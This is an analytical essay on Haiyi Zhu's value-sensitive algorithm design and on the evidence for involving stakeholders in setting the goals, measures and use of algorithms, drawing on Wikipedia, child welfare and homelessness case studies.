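# Haiyi Zhu on stakeholder participation as a route to accountable, aligned AI

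## Zhu's argument and the method of value-sensitive algorithm design

Haiyi Zhu is an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers to suit them. Since 2018 Zhu has argued, usually with co-authors, that stakeholders should help decide an algorithm's goals, how to judge it and how to use it. A stakeholder is anyone who uses an algorithm, runs it or is affected by its results, including both the caseworker who reads a risk score and the family it describes. The argument bears on accountability, the duty of those who build or use a system to answer for it to people who can demand changes or impose consequences. It also bears on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals and respect the values that people intend.

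Zhu studied computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing and changed fields out of an interest in people as well as machines, according to an interview in CMU UXA's *Human AI Interaction*. Zhu's early work was about Wikipedia, and the publications listed in Zhu's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) start in 2011 with research on how its volunteer editors share leadership. From 2021 they include several studies of algorithms in public services, first child welfare and later homelessness. On a personal website, Zhu now describes the research as human-AI interaction and lists design principles for people working with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Zhu is general chair of the 2026 Human-Agent Interaction conference.

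### The argument of 2018

Developers of decision-making software commonly begin by choosing a prediction target, the outcome a model will predict. A child welfare agency might want to predict whether a child will leave home for foster care, and a court might want to predict whether a defendant will commit a crime if released. The developers then train the model on past cases and use it to score new ones. In *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018) argued that this procedure leaves too much out and involves people too late. Zhu and her coauthor Loren Terveen then taught at the University of Minnesota, where Bowen Yu was a doctoral student. Their coauthor Aaron Halfaker worked at the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia.

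Zhu's team argues that an algorithm's single target cannot capture the range of things that matter in a real problem. A child's removal from home, for instance, is an agency's decision and only a rough proxy for how badly anyone treated the child, which is hard to observe. A model that learns from past decisions can also repeat the prejudice in them. The team pointed to reports from the mid-2010s that a tool for predicting reoffending wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Even records free of prejudice would not show how people would like things to be in future. Stakeholders can supply some of what is missing through their values and working knowledge that nobody wrote down. The team concludes that developers should engage them before building the algorithm, while the target and the basic approach are still open.

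The argument is also practical. An accurate system can fail because people reject it or because it drives them away. Experiments had found people unwilling to rely on algorithms even when the algorithms predicted better than humans, and well-meaning beginners had left Wikipedia after automated tools undid their edits.

Even if all of this is true, the premises about knowledge justify only asking people, not giving them a share in the decision. A developer could interview caseworkers and families, learn a great deal from them, and still make every decision alone. Similarly, a doctor needs the patient's account of the pain, but that isn't a reason to let the patient set the dose.

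Part of the gap closes because many design choices are questions of value rather than fact. For example, Wikipedia could put its recruiting effort into editors who already show promise or into beginners who will otherwise leave. The right choice depends on what one wants from Wikipedia, and skill with models gives no one authority on that question. Zhu's method draws on the approach to technology set out in *Value Sensitive Design*, where Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2003) made the general point that values depend on people's interests and desires and do not follow from facts alone.

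But this only undercuts the developer's claim to decide alone. An elected council could settle the matter as well as the stakeholders could. Justifying a role for stakeholders in particular requires a moral premise, something like "people who bear the consequences of a decision are owed a say in it", and Zhu and colleagues did not defend one in 2018. The benefits they named were greater acceptance, less bias in design choices and protection for stakeholders' values. If careful consultation produced the same results, their argument would give no reason to go beyond consultation.

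Zhu has made the point more strongly on some occasions than on others. Zhu gave a general talk, "Bridging AI and HCI", at IBM Research in 2021, in the Stanford HCI Group's *CS547. Human-Computer Interaction Seminar* in November 2022 and at Microsoft Research in January 2023. Its subtitle was about incorporating human values into the development of AI. "Harmonizing Humanity and Technology", which Zhu gave three times in 2023, once as a keynote in a session on mental health data, had a similar subtitle about AI-supported social systems. But a developer can incorporate other people's values without giving up any decision. Zhu's *Community-Centered AI* (2021) goes further, proposing in its abstract that members of a community make decisions collectively by deliberating, with tools that explain the trade-offs so that they can negotiate over them. This is participation in the full sense, a stronger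 conclusion than the 2018 premises support by themselves.

### What the method borrows

Value sensitive design is an approach most closely associated with Batya Friedman of the University of Washington. Friedman and her colleagues define a value as what a person or group considers important in life, and their examples include children, clean air and morning tea. They ask designers to consider both direct stakeholders, who interact with a system or its output, and indirect stakeholders, who don't but are still affected by its use. They note that designers of computerized medical records had often thought about doctors and insurers but too little about patients.

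Designers carry out three kinds of investigation repeatedly, using each to inform the others. In a conceptual investigation, they identify the stakeholders and the values at issue, consider how to trade those values off, and define what a word such as "trust" means in the project. In empirical investigations, they use social science methods such as interviews, surveys and experiments to find out how people understand and rank those values in practice. In a technical investigation, they examine which values the technology's features help or hinder. For example, an online calendar that displays everyone's appointments in detail makes it easy to hold colleagues to account but hard to keep appointments private.

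Participatory design, an older approach, grew out of Scandinavian workplace projects of the 1970s, in which researchers and trade unions designed computer systems with the employees who would have to use them. Its central commitment is the democratic idea that people should help design the tools that will affect their work. Friedman and colleagues share many of its techniques but want designers to consider every kind of value, especially moral ones, and in settings well beyond work.

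Zhu and colleagues took their definition of a value from value sensitive design, along with its attention to people whom a system affects indirectly and its habit of considering both from the start. They took the practice of working alongside a community from participatory design. Earlier designers had applied such methods to products and interfaces, and Zhu's team claimed to be new in applying them to the algorithm itself, including who is considered, what counts as a good match, and where the thresholds are set. The claim seems fair, since Friedman's group presented even their work on a large simulation of land use and transport as a study of its interface and how people interact with it.

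Friedman and colleagues give special weight to values with moral import, and ask whether a right to privacy should trump a matter of taste. Zhu's team dropped this distinction and used "values" interchangeably with motivations, needs and interests. That makes the term easier to work with, since researchers can use a survey to find out what people want, but it leaves the method with no built-in way to tell a claim of justice from a preference.

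### Five steps and a rule for conflicts

The method runs as follows:

1. Identify the stakeholders and learn their motivations, values and goals.
2. Choose algorithmic approaches in the light of what they want, and build prototypes.
3. Settle with the community how to deploy the prototypes, recruit participants and gather feedback.
4. Deploy, collect feedback and revise, more than once.
5. Evaluate the result for acceptance, accuracy and impact.

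The last step is to evaluate whether the algorithm is acceptable in light of stakeholders' values, solves the problem accurately, and benefits the community. Developers usually check only accuracy. The team conceded that their method takes more time and effort, and they did not promise to remove every bias. They aimed for improvement, citing the economist Amartya Sen's view that people can make things more just without first knowing what perfect justice would be.

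Stakeholders will often want incompatible things, so step two needs a rule for choosing among them. The team adapted one from earlier work in value sensitive design. GroupLens, a research lab at the University of Minnesota, calls this rule "value dams and flows" in its summary of the paper. Designers first remove any option that some stakeholders strongly oppose, then favor the remaining options that some stakeholders like. Where preferences still differ, they build several versions in parallel.

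The rule effectively gives each group a veto, so the designer doesn't have to weigh one group's gain against another's loss. But someone has to judge how strong an objection is, and a vetoed option is dropped however much it would have helped others. People also can't veto options that nobody asks them about.

### Recruiting for WikiProjects

Zhu and colleagues tried the method on Wikipedia. A WikiProject is a group of volunteers who look after articles on one subject, such as medicine or military history. These groups help newcomers find collaborators and protect their work from unwarranted deletion, but they were in decline. In July 2017, 506 projects were active, down from a peak of about 2,157, and only 12% of the active projects had more than ten active members. The team wanted a tool to find suitable people to invite.

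They identified three groups of stakeholders: newcomers, the organizers who run the projects, and Wikipedia as a whole. At this stage they consulted only the organizers directly, posting questions on the discussion pages of 23 projects and receiving replies from 59 members of 17 projects. For newcomers and Wikipedia as a whole, they relied on published research.

Two trade-offs emerged. Organizers tended to prefer recruits with some experience, whereas Wikipedia badly needed to retain beginners. Some organizers also thought that a candidate's editing interests were the better sign of fit and that contact with current members meant little, but an analysis of fifteen years of records from over a thousand projects had found that newcomers with either kind of connection did well. The team therefore built algorithms based on each. This was a reasonable way to treat the organizers' testimony, and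 it usefully qualifies the premise about stakeholder knowledge, because people inside a community can be wrong about how it works.

The software could have sent invitations automatically, but the organizers wanted to remain in charge of inviting. One wrote that the point was "not to coldly spam invites by algorithm". The veto ruled out automatic invitations, so the algorithms would make recommendations and organizers would have the final say.

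Candidates had to have made at least five edits in the previous month and never edited a project's own page. The team ranked inexperienced newcomers (5 to 99 edits in total) separately from experienced ones (100 to 999), so that experienced editors would not crowd out beginners. Four algorithms matched candidates to projects.

| Algorithm | What raises a candidate's rank | Average rating, 1 to 5 | Share invited |
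|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Recent edits to the project's articles | 3.24 | 47% |
| Category-based | Similar mix of subjects to the project's | 2.36 | 16% |
| Bonds-based | Messages on current members' talk pages | 2.33 | 22% |
| Co-edit-based | Editing the same articles as current members | 2.76 | 28% |

The category-based algorithm describes each editor and each project by twelve numbers, one for each of Wikipedia's top-level subject categories. It compares the two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions are identical. The co-edit algorithm compares a candidate with a current member by dividing the number of articles both have edited by √a × √b, where a and b are the numbers of articles each has edited. If the candidate has edited 100 articles, the member 400, and they have 20 in common, the score is 20 ÷ (10 × 20), or 0.1.

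Before launching, the team published its plan on a community forum, and organizers chose to sign up. Over six months they received four batches of recommendations. The first batch went badly. Organizers noticed that some of the recommended editors had a history of blocks or vandalism warnings, which the algorithms had never checked, so the team added a filter. It also rewrote the explanations. Because some organizers could not follow the reasoning behind the bonds-based and category-based algorithms, the team withdrew both, then later raised the thresholds and brought the category-based one back. This feedback is the best evidence in the case that stakeholders notice things developers miss.

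Sixteen organizers from 18 projects actively used the tool. They received 385 recommendations, gave 229 ratings and sent 100 invitations. Their comments were warm, though they had volunteered to take part. They invited experienced and inexperienced newcomers at about the same rate, 34% and 32%. The rule-based algorithm did clearly better than the others, and it was the only one whose average rating passed the midpoint of the scale. The comparison is not quite even, because the bonds-based algorithm was withdrawn after the first batch, before the vandalism filter and the higher thresholds were introduced. The ratings also show only what organizers thought of a candidate, not whether they were right to care more about interests than about acquaintance.

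The team compared the number of edits each editor made to the project's articles in the weeks before and after an invitation. The baseline group consisted of editors whom the algorithms had selected but nobody had contacted. Among experienced newcomers, edits fell by 62% in the baseline group and by 19% among those whom organizers invited. The team reported this as a "43% increase" over the baseline, but the figure is the difference between the two declines in percentage points (95% confidence interval 13 to 74). Some decline was probably inevitable, because the algorithms favored people who had just been busy on the project's articles and were unlikely to stay that active.

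The invitations may not have caused the difference. Organizers chose whom to invite and could look through a candidate's history first, so they may have picked people who were going to stay anyway. Zhu and colleagues raised this explanation along with three others: mentoring after the invitation, the standing of the organizer who sent it, and its personal wording.

Their figures allow a rough check of whether selection explains everything. If it does, the experienced newcomers whom organizers saw but didn't invite should have done worse than the baseline, because the organizers had already picked the best. With between a quarter and a third invited, the shortfall should be about 14 to 22 points, assuming that the recommended editors otherwise resembled the baseline group. The measured shortfall was 5 points, but its interval runs from 28 points below the baseline to 19 above, which is consistent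 with both pure selection and no selection at all. To settle the question, the team proposed an experiment in which organizers name everyone they would invite and invitations are then assigned at random among those named.

Inexperienced newcomers showed no benefit from organizers' invitations. The team guessed that they still had too much to learn about Wikipedia to take up the offer, and one newcomer wrote back that they couldn't find the project's page. The tool got beginners invited, which Wikipedia as a whole needed, but there was no sign that it kept them.

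The researchers also sent template invitations to a random selection of suitable editors, and these had no detectable effect on either group. This is the closest the study comes to testing the organizers' objection to automation, and the result somewhat supports them, at least for experienced recruits. The trial did not test the method as a whole, because every algorithm in it was designed through the same five steps, and no group of organizers used a tool that developers had built without consulting them.

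## Who should decide an algorithm's goals, measures and use

The WikiProject organizers had a say in the recruitment algorithm's goals, measures and use. Goals include the system's purpose, what it predicts and whether anyone should build it at all. Measures are the standards for judging it, such as what counts as an error or as unfair treatment. Use is what people do with the output. This division is a reconstruction from papers Zhu wrote with several groups of co-authors. It is useful because the reasons and evidence for including stakeholders differ across the three kinds of decision.

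### Goals

Developers usually build a model from records that an agency already keeps, and the people described in those records may know that the records mean something different from what the developers assume. This is the main reason to include those people in choosing the model's goal. Including them only helps, though, if people without technical training can criticize a system's purpose in some detail.

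For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), Stapleton, Lee and colleagues held seven online workshops with 35 people about predictive risk models, which use government records to score families reported for abuse or neglect. Fourteen participants were parents with personal experience of the system, 20 worked for an agency or had studied child social work, and some belonged to both groups. Only two knew much about the models, so each workshop began with a ten-minute explanation. One diagram showed how developers train a model on past cases, and another showed the stages at which workers see its score. Participants then discussed three questions for an hour. Two of the questions did not mention models, which left people free to talk about child protection itself. In a final design exercise, participants wrote down at least four ideas for changing the models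 or the agencies.

Most participants disliked the models. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Many of their objections would apply even to a perfectly accurate model. The head of one private agency argued that six past cases on a family's record show six occasions when the system failed to help, and that the record "doesn't tell us anything about the people." Participants suggested using the data to evaluate agencies instead, or to advise people who must report suspected abuse, such as teachers, on when not to report. They also proposed changes that don't require a model, such as smaller caseloads and money paid directly to families. A few thought the models might curb individual workers' biases while slower reforms went ahead. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that agencies should not use the models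 at all.

What people say depends partly on what researchers ask them. An earlier team, led by Anna Brown, worked with an agency and asked parents and workers about particular design choices. It recommended more transparency and better communication. Participants in the 2022 workshops instead asked for legal limits on the models and more control for families.

The second study concerned a US county that had housing for fewer than half of its homeless residents and used an algorithm to rank applicants. The algorithm predicted three outcomes for each applicant over the next year if they remained without housing: more than four emergency room visits, at least one mental health hospital stay paid for by Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), and at least one jail booking. It combined the predictions into a score from 1 to 10, which determined the applicant's place on the waiting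 lists.

Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, met 21 people one at a time: four county workers who ran the algorithm, five staff of nonprofit services, and twelve people who were or had been homeless. To help participants criticize the algorithm, the team drew eight comic strips, one for each part of the system's design. Each strip introduced a design choice, then left a panel blank for the participant's own idea. The researchers then showed a few answers from earlier participants, followed by a panel with the county's actual choice. The strips required little reading and showed decisions that the county had described only in long technical reports.

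On learning what the algorithm predicted, one service provider said that "we're measuring more financial cost to systems that have power" than harm to people. A county worker described someone who goes to the emergency room every week, then stops, and turns up living in a tent. That person's health is probably worse, but the record shows fewer visits. Other participants pointed out that free clinics and street medics often keep no records, so the data don't reflect their patients' needs. Some objected to ranking people for housing at all, because they believed everyone has a right to it.

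One good example from interviews like these is enough to show that a problem is possible. The emergency room case shows how a prediction target can differ from the need it stands for, even if no other worker has ever seen it happen. Measuring how often it happens would require the records of many applicants. Small samples are also poor evidence of how common an opinion is. Stapleton's team recruited 13 people through an organization for parents with experience of the system, and people with a grievance have more reason to sign up, so "19 of 32" is not an estimate of what parents or caseworkers in general think. Neither study tested the participants' proposals.

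A serious objection to letting these participants set the goals is that others have a stake too. Child welfare agencies exist for children, but the workshops excluded anyone under 18 and included only one former foster youth and one adoptee. A parent's wish to be left alone and a child's need for protection are usually compatible, but they conflict in the cases that an agency is there to catch. In the housing study, rejecting the ranking would not have produced more housing, and allocating it would still have required some rule, even if that rule was a lottery. The two studies make a good case for letting affected people challenge a goal, but a weaker one for letting them choose it alone.

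### Measures

Aaron Halfaker built ORES, a service that scores Wikipedia edits by how likely they are to be damaging. Its predictions would have been more accurate if the models had considered how people reacted to an editor's past work, for instance by issuing warnings. Halfaker left the warnings out because he didn't want to look at "rap sheets", and he estimated that reviewers had to check almost twice as many edits as a result. No accuracy test can show whether he was right, because that depends on how much of the reviewers' time a fair hearing for each editor is worth. Stakeholders therefore have a claim to help choose measures, since the choice determines whose burdens are counted.

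Smith, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Community in the Loop*, interviewed Halfaker and 15 others who built, studied or relied on ORES. They found five values that people in different roles shared: reducing the work of maintaining Wikipedia, keeping human judgment as the final authority, supporting different ways of working, engaging positively with all kinds of editors, and building trust in both people and algorithms. The team had expected the groups to stress different values and was surprised to find no obvious conflict between the groups. They did find tension between the values themselves. For example, undoing a bad edit within seconds saves work but can drive away a newcomer who meant well.

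The right measure also depends on the use. Precision is the share of flagged edits that really are damaging, and recall is the share of damaging edits that the system flags. Editors were willing to accept lower precision in return for higher recall, provided that a person checked each flag. But one developer built a bot for Spanish Wikipedia that undid edits automatically on the strength of ORES scores, at a setting where it was wrong 75% of the time. It ran for weeks because the community had no way to turn it off. (The Wikimedia Foundation has since moved its prediction models to a newer service, Lift Wing.)

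The agreement between groups is weaker evidence than it seems. Smith and colleagues had trouble recruiting newcomers, and the people with the most reason to complain about hasty reversals have already left Wikipedia. Halfaker co-wrote the paper and was one of its subjects, though he took no part in the analysis. The team posted a draft on a Wikipedia forum, where editors agreed with the five values, but these editors, too, were people who had stayed.

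People agree less about fairness in child welfare. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), Cheng, Bullock and colleagues asked eight social work students and four parents about three standards of fairness. Under "unawareness", a model ignores a characteristic such as race. Under "statistical parity", it rates the same share of each group as high-risk. Under "equalized odds", it makes each kind of error at the same rate in every group.

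Equalized odds and statistical parity can conflict. Suppose that 40 of 100 children in one group are truly at high risk and 20 of 100 in another. A model catches three-quarters of the high-risk children in both groups and wrongly flags a tenth of the rest, so it satisfies equalized odds. But it flags 36 children in the first group (30 + 6) and 23 in the second (15 + 8), which violates statistical parity. Without a better model, equalizing the totals would mean missing more high-risk children in the first group or wrongly flagging more children in the second.

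Equalized odds was the most popular standard, with 66.7% support against 43.3% for statistical parity and 41.7% for unawareness. Its support came from eight of the twelve participants, each of whom gave the same answer about age, sex, race and the other characteristics. Some participants thought they were being asked whether equal rates would be enough for fairness, some whether fairness requires equal rates, and some whether anyone should force a model to produce them. When the team showed them 14 pairs of invented cases and asked which child the model should put first, they agreed unanimously on only one pair, in which one allegation was plainly more serious. The study is better evidence that ordinary people can reason about these standards than that they prefer any one of them.

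Even accuracy depends on human judgment, because it measures how often a model agrees with labels that people supplied. If six out of ten editors call an edit damaging, a single label leaves out the views of the other four. The system in *Wikibench* (2024) lets Wikipedia editors build the evaluation data themselves and help shape how it is collected. In a field study, the resulting datasets recorded where editors agreed, disagreed or were unsure. This represents disagreement better than a vote on a definition does. It still leaves open whether the people who run a model will act on the results, and *Wikibench* calls for more work on giving communities a say in how evaluators use the data.

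People asked to judge a system that affects them may also simply approve of whatever benefits them. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested this with 579 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks. They told the workers that the site was trying out an algorithm to award a qualification that gives access to better-paid tasks. Each worker read a description of the algorithm's development and a table of its error rates for different groups, and then learned whether they had passed. The researchers had made up the description and assigned the results at random, as they explained afterwards.

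Workers rated the algorithm 1.04 points less fair on a seven-point scale if they failed than if they passed (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.26). Error rates that differed sharply by sex, age and race lowered its rating by only 0.41 points. The way the organization developed the algorithm mattered far less. The descriptions varied in who built it, whether it used machine learning or experts' rules, how much the organization published about it, and whether staff reviewed its decisions. None of these had a significant effect on average, and together they explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

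Some of them did change how people reacted to bias. Unequal error rates lowered people's ratings by about a point more when an outside company had built the algorithm than when an in-house team had, and by about half a point more when the organization was open about how the algorithm worked than when it wasn't.

Zhu and colleagues had claimed greater acceptance as one benefit in 2018. The experiment undermines that benefit if acceptance is supposed to show that a system is fair, because people can accept an unfair system when they did well out of it. But the experiment did not test participation. The workers who stood to gain or lose had no part in designing the algorithm in any version, and at most read a sentence about the process.

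### Use

Frontline workers see things about a case that aren't in any record, which is the obvious reason to let them decide how to use an algorithm's score. The best-studied example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced in August 2016 to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A caseworker takes the call, gathers information and makes a recommendation before running the tool. A supervisor then sees the report and the score and decides whether to investigate.

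The first version contained two models. One predicted whether somebody would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate. Each model scored every child from 1 to 20, and workers saw the highest score for any child in the report. A foster care score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" investigation, but a supervisor could override this by documenting the reasons. Supervisors did so for 21% of the children concerned.

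Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child scoring 15 or more and nobody else. They also observed and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors. Shortly before the researchers were due to present the paper, county employees told them that the county used different data and rules for excluding cases, and that the variable identifying individual children contained errors. The county sent new data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran every calculation in an *Extended Analysis*. The table gives the share of Black and white children whom the county investigated, and the share it would have investigated by score alone.

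| | Original data: Black, white (gap in points) | County's new data: Black, white (gap in points) |
|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5%, 41.2% (11.3) | 50.5%, 42.7% (7.8) |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71.0%, 51.0% (20.0) | 67.9%, 50.0% (17.9) |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8%, 52.8% (9.0) | 50.2%, 43.1% (7.1) |

The main result held in both the original and the new data. Workers using the tool treated Black and white children less unequally than the tool alone would have, and in the original analysis this was true for every cutoff from 10 upward. This is a good argument against automating the decision, which the county said it never did. But the comparison is with a hypothetical policy, and the new data show little sign that the actual gap changed after the tool arrived. It was 7.8 points before and 7.1 after.

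A second finding changed with the new data. The tool alone had first looked more accurate than the workers, by 51.0% to 46.5%, but now looked slightly less accurate, by 48.4% to 50.4%, so the team withdrew any conclusion about which was better. The comparison was unreliable in any case, because an investigation can itself lead to a child's removal, so the decision affects the outcome used to judge it.

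All these figures are for the first version of the tool. In November 2018 the county replaced it with a second version, which dropped data on public assistance and added birth records. The second version was still in use when the paper appeared in April 2022, and the figures do not show how the county screens calls in 2026.

According to GroupLens' blog post of the same title (2022), most of the workers had not set out to reduce racial disparities and called the reduction a side effect of looking at each case as a whole. One worker checked criminal records only for signs of drug abuse, and regarded a prison term from ten years earlier as irrelevant. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) studied how social workers at a US agency made such decisions with a model's help. How much workers relied on the score depended on what they knew about the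 family, what they thought the model could and couldn't do, and pressure from the organization. They also knew that the model predicted something other than what they were trying to decide, so a worker who overrides a score may be correcting a poor choice of prediction target.

Discretion can also make things worse. Cheng and colleagues cite Alex Albright's study of bail hearings, in which judges departed from an algorithm's recommendations in ways that left Black defendants worse off relative to white defendants than following the recommendations would have.

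There is also evidence that a tool can improve workers' decisions. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which child protection workers had access to a risk score for some decisions and not others, and were free to ignore it. Access reduced the racial gap in investigations among children with low scores, perhaps because workers who saw the score compared a Black child with other low-risk children instead of with a stereotype. Hospital records suggest that children's wellbeing also improved. This design is stronger than a comparison with a hypothetical policy. The results count against the fear of many workshop participants that such models would entrench racial bias, at least at this agency.

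Letting frontline workers make the final decision does not give families a say in it. Caseworkers have power over the people they assess, and some workshop participants thought the models increased it. The workers themselves may also have little authority in practice. In the housing study, county workers who distrusted a score could run a questionnaire instead, but one said that "we're really not supposed to do that." The same worker had heard that the developers told staff not to ask how the algorithm arrived at its scores. When a man with schizophrenia who had spent two years in abandoned houses scored only three, the worker had to file a special request to get him considered for housing.

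## Where participation falls short: power, tokenism and disagreement

The county worker who distrusted a housing score could complain about it and file a special request, but couldn't change the score or the rules for using it. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, writing about US urban renewal and anti-poverty programs, described an eight-rung "ladder of citizen participation" that separates having a voice from having power. On the bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials stage participation to win people over or to correct their attitudes. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people may receive information and give their views, but officials keep the right to decide. Arnstein called these three rungs tokenism. People hold some of the power to decide only on the top three rungs, partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

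### One meeting, three kinds of power

Suppose a child welfare agency buys a risk model and then asks families at a meeting what they think of it. The meeting is tokenism as a way of deciding whether to buy the model, however sincerely the staff listen, because the agency has already bought it. A community advocate quoted in *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) described this sequence: "the feedback is provided but the tool is already created."

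The purchase may have left other choices open, such as which score triggers an investigation, whether workers can override it, and whether the agency renews the contract. If the agency is willing to change these in response to what families say, the families have some influence, though they still depend on its goodwill. If their representatives can vote on these choices, they share the decision. In a 2026 impact assessment toolkit, the research institute Data & Society advises engaging communities before deployment, but says that engaging them later still builds public knowledge and prepares people to take part in future. That benefit is real, but much of it goes to people affected by later systems.

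Arnstein's ladder doesn't measure accountability, so a higher rung doesn't guarantee more of it. Families can hold the agency to account if they, or a body acting for them, can obtain the model's error rates, make the agency explain them, and impose some consequence when the explanation is poor, such as suspending the model. They could have these powers without any vote on the design. Representatives who had voted for a particular cutoff would share responsibility for its mistakes and might be slow to complain about them.

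In the WikiProject study, organizers had the final say on invitations, which puts that decision well above tokenism. But Wikipedia's editors had power before the researchers arrived. Zhu and colleagues recount that in 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation released Media Viewer, a new image display with defects that hid who had made a photo and how it was licensed. Editors fought the change, and the dispute over who had the right to decide damaged their trust in the developers. By 2017, Wikipedia's policy warned that people running disruptive research projects could lose their editing privileges. Zhu's team took this history as a reason to learn a community's norms before intervening. It also gives reason to doubt that the method would work as well elsewhere, since a family under investigation has no comparable power over the agency investigating it.

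### The difficulties named in 2018

Zhu's team acknowledged several difficulties. People can't usefully criticize an algorithm they don't understand, and the team had trouble explaining even its own fairly simple ones. Research on explainable AI was of limited help, because critics had found that it relied on researchers' intuitions about what makes a good explanation, with little evidence that other people could use the results. The comic strips in the later housing study avoided much of this problem by explaining design choices without the mathematics.

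Turning what people say into changes to an algorithm is also hard. An editor may want a tool to be kinder to beginners, but nobody has a general method for turning that wish into model settings. The Model Card Authoring Toolkit, which Zhu and others presented in 2022, instead shows community members a range of models with different trade-offs, and they discuss which one best fits their shared values. In workshops, members of the English and Dutch Wikipedias used it to set the threshold for a model that predicts the quality of edits. The toolkit suits choices along a scale, such as how many good edits to flag by mistake in order to catch more bad ones. It doesn't help someone who objects to the prediction target if every model on offer has the same target.

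Even people who understand the options may disagree about them. An algorithm used in bail or child welfare affects many people at once, so giving each person their own version would not solve the problem. Zhu's team asked how to combine the views of a very large number of people, some involved at every stage and others at only one, and left the question open. The 2022 toolkit and Zhu's 2021 talk on community-centered AI rely on deliberation, which may narrow a disagreement without ending it.

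The team's fourth difficulty was that companies and government agencies might deliberately hide how their algorithms make decisions. They wrote that legislation would have to deal with this. They were right to concede this, because a method for consulting people can't make an unwilling organization use it.

The usual reply to worries about the method's extra time and effort is that failure would be worse. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, used a fraud detection system for over two years before discovering that more than 90% of the cases it flagged were false, and the errors affected hundreds of thousands of people. The example shows how much harm a failure can do, but the argument also requires evidence that deliberation would have prevented such a failure.

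### Deliberating before an agency commits

*The Situate AI Guidebook*, which Zhu co-authored, is meant to help agencies decide whether to develop or adopt a system at all. The team designed it over eight months with 32 people: seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers and eleven community advocates. It contains 132 questions, with 52 on goals and intended use, 38 on society and law, 24 on the organization's ability to govern the system, and 18 on data and modeling. For one question, staff imagine that the tool perfectly improves the outcome it targets, then consider what problems this might create elsewhere.

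The agency appoints a facilitator, who chooses topics and invites people to a workshop. To save time, the guidebook recommends only 19 of the 52 questions on goals and leaves the rest optional. After the discussion, the facilitator writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, the main arguments against it and any remaining tasks. The agency then publishes the report, holds public meetings and opens an online forum for comments.

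Kawakami and colleagues originally required the workshop to reach a consensus before a project could go ahead, but they dropped the rule after participants told them it might be impractical and unnecessary. Recording the counter-arguments is more honest than forcing agreement, but it leaves the final decision to the agency. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a proposal for city governments, is somewhat stricter. At each stage of a project, the city must determine whether disputed values need deliberation before it can use a system's output to justify action. To keep a system running, it must also report where people still disagree and the outcome of the deliberation.

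The guidebook corrects the timing in the hypothetical case by putting discussion before the purchase, but it does much less about power. Community advocates helped write the questions, but the current version is for an agency's own employees. Families are consulted when the public report comes out, after those employees have made a recommendation. The guidebook suggests inviting community members to workshops on society and law, but treats data and modeling as a topic for AI practitioners. This seems a mistake, because in the housing study people outside the technical team pointed out gaps in the data.

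*Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), a critique of AI ethics toolkits, recommended that they support non-technical work, help users engage non-technical stakeholders, and treat ethics as a problem for collective action. The *Situate AI Guidebook* clearly follows the first two recommendations, but it has less to offer an employee who thinks a project should stop and needs allies. The agencies planned to pilot the guidebook, and its project page labels it a work in progress. The best test would be whether agencies that use it turn down systems they would otherwise have adopted.

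### What limits the people in charge

Zhu's early work paid more attention to what stakeholders want than to what officials can give them. *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024), with Zhu as a senior author, focuses on the officials. It draws on interviews with 16 people at three US agencies: six agency leaders, six research and development staff, two frontline managers and two frontline workers. The guidebook also draws on some of these interviews, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

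The officials had less control than their positions suggest. One city used a vendor's tool to assess the condition of its roads, and a council member noticed that the scores favored investment in some of the wealthiest neighborhoods. When the city asked why, the vendor said the information was proprietary. Officials said that if they demanded stricter contracts, vendors could sell to somebody else. Vendors also added AI features to existing software through routine updates, without telling the city. In the hypothetical case, an agency might agree with every objection the families raised and still be unable to find out how its own model works.

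The courts were another constraint. Frontline workers feared that a lawyer would use a low risk score to argue for returning children to a home that the workers considered dangerous. Lawyers at some agencies had advised against building new tools because the output could be used as evidence against the agency in a lawsuit. This gives officials a reason to avoid creating the records that accountability depends on.

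Staff who wanted to involve communities often didn't know whom to approach, how to pay them or how to hold meetings outside office hours. One staff member said that letting a community drive some of the decisions "still feels a little foreign." But one agency got advice on ethical questions from an outside committee that included parent advocates and people who had been in foster care, so these obstacles can be overcome.

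Managers also misread frontline workers' objections. They tended to blame them on ignorance about AI or fear of losing jobs, and tried to "convince" workers of its value. A worker who had helped test a tool had a more practical complaint, that the model would depend on frontline staff entering data consistently. Workers wanted a say in what the model predicted and whether they could depart from its score, but managers usually brought them in to test a nearly finished tool. One worker had seen colleagues run a test tool without really evaluating it, perhaps because they lacked time or feared insulting the developers.

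The study interviewed only two frontline workers, so it can't establish how common these complaints are. It also interviewed nobody from the affected communities. Its evidence about officials is stronger, partly because the three agencies were, in Kawakami and colleagues' view, relatively advanced in their thinking about responsible AI. If staff at such agencies struggle to involve the public, others probably do too.

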